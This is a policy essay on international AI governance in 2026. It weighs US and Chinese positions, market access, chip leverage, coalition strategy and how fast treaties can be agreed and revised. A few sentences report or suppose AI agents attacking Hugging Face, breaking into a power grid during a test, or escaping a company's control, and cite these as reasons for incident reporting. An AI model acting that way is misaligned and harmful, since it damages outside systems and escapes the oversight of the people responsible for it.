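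At home, the administration prefers voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to AP, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord covers more of the companies racing to build AGI than the Paris Call, which Google and Meta did not sign, and an auditor might discover a breach. But the accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", the government has no legal power to enforce it.

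Trump has refused to slow development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His government still talks to others about safety, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did at the Paris meeting that month.

### The Chinese position

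China says it wants global AI rules with the UN at their centre. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. It also proposes a system for testing AI risks and sharing information about threats, but sets no threshold at which a developer would have to stop. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai, he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host there. It would coordinate AI development and rules, and help poorer countries use AI.

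Chinese officials argue that a few countries should not monopolise the technology. Their specific grievance is that the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. If a treaty froze capabilities while those restrictions remained, China might stay behind permanently. The UN also suits China because many developing countries vote with it there. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in July.

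China regulates its AI developers quite strictly. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a public chatbot before launching it, though the authorities have concentrated on political and illegal content. The government can therefore already delay a release, and it could use the same power to enforce a rule on dangerous capabilities, although that would require different tests.

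China has been much more cautious about binding itself. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it supports a ban on "unacceptable" ones, but it counts a weapon as unacceptable only if, among other features, nobody can stop it and it kills indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon. None of the UN texts on AI that China has supported limits developers. China might accept a limit if the United States did, but the United States has opposed limits, so China has not yet had to decide.

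### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to revive them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

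The United States and China now handle AI mainly through their trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, these teams already meet regularly and will probably concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the teams' September talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Negotiating AI alongside trade makes it easier to exchange concessions on chips for concessions on safety, but a tariff dispute could interrupt the safety talks.

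After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. According to Stan, Kratsios wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

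Bessent had fairly practical hopes for November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so an exchange did take place by the deadline, at least between the leaders. Two results emerged:

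- Bessent said on television that both leaders wanted people to be involved in any military decision made with AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, this meant that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.
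- Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control". None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an actual exchange of testing methods.

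Trump's announcement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add guardrails. A day before the announcement, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he had warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He may see no contradiction, since he described the guardrails as something for "the two of us", and a deal with one rival leaves him more control than a vote among 193 states.

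The incident channel could become useful sooner. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese electricity network during a test, a quick explanation might stop Chinese officials from treating it as an American attack. But an alert after an accident doesn't make the next model safer, and neither government has slowed its developers. The US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. The Straits Times reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

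### Closing a market

Other states have some power over developers in the meantime. Their strongest power is probably that they can restrict access to their markets. Macron has suggested making safety principles a condition of entering a market, and the European Union already has a law of this kind. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order these developers to withdraw a model and to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

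Suppose a developer expects $40 billion in profit over the next two years and could gain another $5 billion by skipping the required tests. There is a 60% chance that a group of countries would find out and close its markets to the developer for both years.

- If 15% of the profit comes from those countries, the expected loss is 60% of $6 billion, or $3.6 billion. The developer skips the tests.
- If 30% comes from them, the expected loss is $7.2 billion. The developer runs the tests. The break-even share is about 21%.
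- Now suppose that skipping the tests also raises the developer's chance of reaching AGI first by five percentage points, and that coming first is worth $1 trillion. The gain from this alone is $50 billion. Even the certain loss of every customer in the world for two years would cost only $40 billion.

The last case is too pessimistic if the developer needs its sales to pay for chips, because losing customers could then also make it lose the race. It is realistic if investors or a government will cover a few years of losses in the hope of winning.

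A developer can also avoid the choice by selling different models in different places. In 2024 Meta kept new versions of its Llama models out of the EU because it considered the rules there too unpredictable. A company could offer Europeans an older, tested model and sell its newest one elsewhere. It would lose some European sales, but much less than 30% of its profit.

A country that closes its market to a model also hurts itself, because its own users lose access. If four of five comparable models pass the tests, a hospital that used the fifth can switch. But if the fifth is far better than the rest, the hospital's competitors abroad will have a tool that its own suppliers lack. The threat to close a market is therefore most credible when several developers have models of similar quality and at least one of them complies.

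The United States might retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A group that depends on American chips would have to decide whether it could withstand such measures before it blocked a model.

### Machines, buildings and testers

Some smaller countries control equipment that every frontier developer needs. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals used with them, and two of the three makers of the special memory in AI chips are South Korean. This control has already affected China, because the Dutch government, at American urging, has blocked exports of ASML's most advanced machines there since 2019.

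A ban on ASML's sales would be harder to use against the United States. Most of the machines that make chips for American developers are in Taiwan, which relies on American weapons for its defence. ASML also makes the light source, an essential part of its machines, in California. A ban would be a slow way to restrain a developer that hopes to finish the race in two or three years, because machines already installed would keep producing chips, but it could support a longer agreement.

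Countries that host data centres can regulate them directly. A government in the Gulf or Scandinavia could license a new site only if the operator registered its chips and admitted inspectors. But a developer who disliked the conditions could build elsewhere, so host countries would have to agree on common conditions. KJZZ reports that Trump said on 20 November that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, host countries will have influence only over existing American sites.

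Offering to test models is a gentler way to influence companies, since they may want the help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute at the Paris meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could monitor models in different ways. A company that respects these testers learns of faults early, and other governments could use the results to decide which models to keep out. However, a hostile company could refuse testing until it wanted to sell its models.

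American states could also help. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, already has a law on frontier models. The state could add an international test to that law even if the federal government rejected the test. Such a rule might not survive, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If it did survive, it would cover what developers do within the United States, which foreign rules on market access mostly don't.

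### What would leak out?

A rule leaks if the activity it restrains moves to places where the rule doesn't apply. Companies can relocate, but a frontier developer is unlikely to do so suddenly because it has thousands of employees and enormous data centres. Activity can move more easily if the developer builds its next data centre in a country with laxer rules, or if the members' rules raise its costs and it loses customers to a competitor under laxer rules.

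Open-weight models can escape a standard more easily than companies can. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average. Suppose a leading developer builds a model that can find serious flaws in banking software, and a standard requires six months of tests and repairs before release. If an open-weight model from a non-member can do the same three months later, criminals can use it while the first model is still being held back. The standard would give banks three months to fix their software, which is useful but only half the time intended.

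Members could stop their own cloud companies from running an untested model. This would keep most businesses from using it, but it would not stop a criminal with his own chips. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so a standard without China would be weakest against misuse by people who download a model. Without the United States, it would be weakest against loss of control of the most capable systems, which mostly come from American companies.

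American opponents of a slowdown can argue against going first because a three-month lead would disappear if American developers stopped for three months and Chinese developers kept their pace. The followers would probably slow down somewhat, however. Some of them train their models on the output of better ones, a method called distillation, and all of them can learn from what the leaders sell or publish. If a leader holds back its newest model, the followers can't learn from it in these ways.

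### Which states should join first?

The strongest argument for beginning with the United States and China is that a deal between them would cover nearly the whole race. Each can also punish the other without asking a court or the Security Council, because the United States can withhold chips and China can withhold the rare metals that many electronic products need. Limiting the pace of development almost certainly requires a deal between them. In the example above, no market closure could outweigh a $50 billion gain, but an American president might accept a limit if he could see that Chinese developers had stopped too.

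In August 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty the following June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join until 1992. AI standards could not wait that long for major powers to join, but the treaty included the two countries with the largest arsenals from the start.

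This order's main weakness is that everyone else has to wait. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and the public still doesn't know what their guardrails will contain. The two could also settle for a military understanding that doesn't cover commercial developers.

A coalition of other states can begin without permission from the United States or China. It could agree on tests, require them for any model sold in its markets and improve them as evaluators learn more. Each new member would increase the number of customers a careless developer could lose, as happened when the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. A company that had paid for the tests would have a reason to ask its own government to require them of competitors. If the two countries later wanted a deal, they could adopt methods evaluators had already tried instead of spending years inventing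 them.

This order suits minimum safety standards better than a limit on the pace of AI development. It is vulnerable to the kind of American pressure that weakened the global minimum tax and helped stop the carbon price on shipping. A coalition would be easier to defend if it applied the same tests to its own developers, such as Mistral, and admitted any foreign model that passed.

A coalition of willing countries can set standards while the United States and China hold their own talks. Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it leads the G20, which includes both powers, in 2027, according to Libnanews. British officials could use that year to agree on tests with the coalition while the two powers negotiate over chips and incidents. They should probably not make the coalition's rules depend on a deal between the two powers, since either one could then postpone the rules by delaying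 the deal.

### Rules that others wrote

Poorer states could reasonably object to either order. In one, the two countries with the most AI write the limits and ask everyone else to accept them. In the other, a group of mostly rich countries writes the tests, and a company in Kenya or Bangladesh can't sell its product there until it passes. Even if the rule is sensible, it will burden people who had no say in it, and they may suspect that the countries that wrote it want to keep competitors out.

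The same complaint arose over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although countries without the bomb won concessions before it was finished. India still refused to join and tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI coalition would want India as an early member because of its many software engineers and enormous number of users.

China's partnerships give poorer governments an alternative to joining a coalition. If the coalition offered them only inspections and closed markets while China offered models and training, many would choose China. Poorer governments would be right to ask for something in return for joining. The coalition could divide votes on its rules equally between rich and poor members, as the ozone fund divides the seats on its committee. It could also pay for evaluators in member countries to test models in local languages.

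## Can rules be agreed and revised fast enough?

AI models will keep improving while states negotiate the first standard, whichever states take part. Governments have agreed on some treaties within months of starting talks, but the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than twelve years.

### How long did earlier agreements take?

The table counts from the start of formal talks, or from the nearest comparable step, such as the first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

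| Agreement | Talks began | Text adopted | Took effect | Start to adoption | Start to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nuclear accident conventions | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 and February 1987 | 2 months | 3 and 7 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 2 years 1 month |
| UN's AI Panel and Dialogue | September 2024 (promise) | August 2025 | February 2026 (Panel appointed) and July 2026 (first Dialogue) | 11 months | 17 and 21 months |
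| Global minimum tax | January 2019 | October 2021 | January 2024, in the first countries | 2 years 9 months | 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 12 years 6 months | 17 years 1 month |

The Montreal Protocol took longer than it appears, because diplomats had first spent three years on its framework convention. Inspections were a major reason for the delay in agreeing a chemical weapons treaty, as the Soviet Union refused to accept mandatory inspections at short notice until 1987. An AI treaty with inspectors would raise the same difficulty. Even without inspection powers, the UN's two AI bodies took 21 months to start work.

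AI's progress over such periods is hard to measure exactly. In January 2026 METR found that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days when measured from 2024. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months to under five by February.

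If their length doubled every eight months, the tasks would become about six times as long during the UN's 21 months. They would become 18 times as long with a doubling time of five months, and nearly 150 times as long with METR's 89 days. The last figure is not reliable, but even a sixfold increase is a large change for negotiators trying to agree on a threshold.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen more steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would rise about 25 points in 21 months, roughly the difference between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). Different editions of the index give slightly different scores for the same model, and a point on the index doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of danger.

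### The two conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had found radioactive particles on their shoes. Other governments lost two days in which they could have warned people about contaminated milk or vegetables.

On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an international system for prompt warnings. A week later the IAEA's board asked government experts to draft two conventions. The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and finished both drafts. The agency's members adopted them at a special session on 26 September.

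The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and its own protective measures, and keep this up to date.

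Under the second convention, a state can ask other members or the IAEA for help after an accident. A state asked for help must quickly say whether it can provide it and on what terms, but it may refuse. The convention also settles who directs a foreign team, who pays, and what legal protection the team has, so governments don't have to negotiate these points during an emergency.

The experts could work quickly because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The new duties also demanded little of states, since none had to change or close a reactor. The notification convention needed only three states to accept it, and took effect thirty days after the third did.

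Governments left the harder questions out of the two conventions they adopted after the Chernobyl explosion. States have no duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. The state where an accident happens decides whether the release matters to its neighbours, and neither convention makes it compensate them. Above all, neither sets safety standards for reactors. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety only in June 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion. Even then, it relies on peer review and general duties instead of detailed technical limits.

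### Have the AI incidents of 2026 had a similar effect?

About ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents with national security implications (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). The White House announced an incident channel within days. This was quicker than the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents, but the channel covers only two states, and neither has published a rule on what it must report.

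Wider efforts have gathered signatures more easily than they have created obligations. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the call for control of frontier models had the support of 32 states by 20 November, up from 20 at its launch. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French announcement of the Paris Call gave no timetable for carrying it out. When a reporter suggested using the General Assembly's September meeting for an AI summit, Guterres said there was no time to prepare one (Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*). By contrast, the IAEA's board met within four weeks of the Chernobyl explosion in 1986.

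One reason for the weaker response is that an AI attack can be much harder to trace than Chernobyl's fallout, which reached much of Europe and could be measured by any country with the right instruments. In November a cyberattack disabled services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

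Before a state could promise in a notification treaty to warn others of AI incidents, it would have to require its developers to report them. A government usually learns quickly that one of its reactors has exploded, but it may not know that a company's agents have escaped unless the company reports it. The OECD's common reporting format could serve as a first draft, much as the IAEA's guidelines did. Governments could probably agree on such a treaty within months, but it would only improve warnings and wouldn't make any model safer before release.

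### Changing a rule without a new treaty

Under a *framework convention* like the one Singapore proposed, states could leave an AI threshold to a later protocol, which is useful while scientists still disagree about the right measure. But each protocol normally needs ratification, which can be slow. States agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the first under the 1992 UN climate convention, in 1997, but it took effect only in 2005. Protocols would be better used for new kinds of duty, such as a limit on AI research without human direction, than for every change to a threshold's value.

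The Montreal Protocol's members can change the limits and deadlines for chemicals it already covers more quickly, through an *adjustment*. They try to reach consensus, but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer members. The change binds every member six months after official notice, without ratification. In September 2007, members moved the phase-out of HCFCs in poorer countries from 2040 to 2030, and the change took effect in May 2008. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

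An AI treaty could apply the same procedure to training computation. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and efficiency triples every year, so that developers need only a third as much computation for the same result. If members vote to cut the threshold to a third and the cut takes effect six months later, efficiency will have risen by another factor of 1.7 by then. Members would do better to vote on several years of cuts at once and correct them later. Limiting how much computation a finished model may use would require an amendment, because it would be a new kind of limit.

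Under the IMO's *tacit acceptance* procedure, an amendment to the main ship safety treaty takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members object, or members whose fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage do. That date is at least eighteen months after governments are notified. The previous treaty required two-thirds of members to explicitly accept each amendment, and none of the six sets of amendments they adopted between 1966 and 1973 came into force.

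Copying the tonnage rule for AI would be a mistake, because if states with half the world's computing power could block a new threshold, the United States could do so alone. Negotiators could instead count only the number of objecting states, but the United States might then refuse to join. Tacit acceptance also applies only after members have adopted an amendment, and the IMO's carbon price never reached that step.

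ICAO's detailed standards are in annexes to its founding treaty. Two-thirds of its 36-member Council can change an annex, and the change takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of all member states disapproves. An AI council could use the same procedure to update testing methods. A state could reject a new method, but other states could then refuse models tested under the old one.

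Rules can take longer to apply than the legal minimum, however. After a Malaysia Airlines plane disappeared in March 2014, ICAO's Council adopted a standard in November 2015 for tracking airliners at least every fifteen minutes. Airlines didn't have to comply until November 2018, because they and their regulators needed time to prepare. AI developers can change software faster than airlines can re-equip a fleet, but a regulator would still need time to train staff for a new test.

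The fastest way to revise a threshold is to let a technical body set it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself change the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the European Parliament and the member governments normally have three months to object. An international treaty could similarly let a committee of evaluators choose any figure between 10^25 and 10^26. If efficiency tripled each year and the committee lowered the threshold to match, it would reach the bottom of that range in about two years and need a new mandate.

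Governments may hesitate to give experts this power, because a threshold also decides which companies bear the costs. Under the UN's 1971 treaty on psychotropic substances, experts at the World Health Organization assess a new drug, but a commission of 53 states votes on whether to control it. The decision takes full effect after 180 days. This compromise suits products that their makers keep changing. For AI, evaluators could recommend a new capability threshold and a similar commission could vote on it.

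All these devices are much slower if each national parliament then has to pass a new law. Parliaments could avoid this by writing "the current international threshold" into the law instead of a figure, though some constitutions limit how far a parliament can hand over such decisions.

### Is a hurried rule better than a late one?

Critics of quick rules worry that governments will lock in the wrong measure. Suppose a 2023 treaty had supervised only models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which could solve much harder problems by reasoning for longer before answering. The treaty would have missed this source of improvement. Companies might have planned their training runs to stay just below the limit, and the public might have assumed that any model below it was safe.

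The usual answer to slow revision is to give a rule an expiry date or have states review it after a fixed time. A rule with an expiry date can lapse without a replacement, as New START did in February 2026, so a state that dislikes the rule only has to block its renewal. A rule under review stays in force during the talks, but a deadlock can keep a bad rule in place for years.

A treaty could combine the two. Duties to test models and report incidents would remain until members replaced them, while the computation threshold would fall every year unless members voted to stop it. Delay would no longer weaken the rule, although the threshold might eventually cover harmless models if members could not agree to stop the cuts. Fast procedures also make it easier to loosen rules under pressure, so a treaty could require more votes to loosen a rule than to tighten it.

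The critics' objection is strongest against a hard limit on development, since a limit set too low stops useful research and one set too high gives false reassurance. The objection is much weaker against incident reporting, access for evaluators or a registry of new chips, because governments will need these whichever measure of danger they eventually choose. Governments could adopt such rules quickly and take more time to agree on a hard limit.

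### The dates ahead in 2027

In Barbados, Guterres asked for a framework on AI risks "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*), which makes it due by 23 November 2027. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as neither a treaty nor regulation, so it would not bind developers even if it arrived on time.

It is also unclear who will lead the work after Guterres leaves. The Security Council had held ten straw polls by 30 November without agreeing on a successor. Eleven of the fifteen members backed the leading candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, but two permanent members opposed her, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026). Some diplomats expect a caretaker, who could keep the talks going but would probably find it harder to press the great powers.

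The next Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments on common priorities for AI governance. The results will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact in September. Safety may not be the top priority for governments. They ranked capacity building highest in the consultations before the 2026 Dialogue, while most other groups were mainly concerned with safety, according to People Matters' *'Every country has a seat at the table'*.

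Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the summit Britain will host on 27 and 28 November, a few days after Guterres's deadline. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says Britain will probably avoid any major step in Miami and start private talks instead.

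In those talks, Britain may soon be asking for independent oversight from governments that have just endorsed a lighter approach. In the weeks before Xi's September visit to Washington, every G20 member endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", which advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at the December summit. The principles are non-binding, and their call for governments and companies to vet new technologies together leaves room for shared tests.

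The G20 can act quickly in a crisis. In April 2009, less than seven months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, its leaders agreed in London to enlarge an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. But the G20 has no permanent staff, and its presidency changes every year. If the compact contained a threshold, G20 members would have to ask another organisation to keep it up to date, as they relied on the OECD for the detailed work on the minimum tax.
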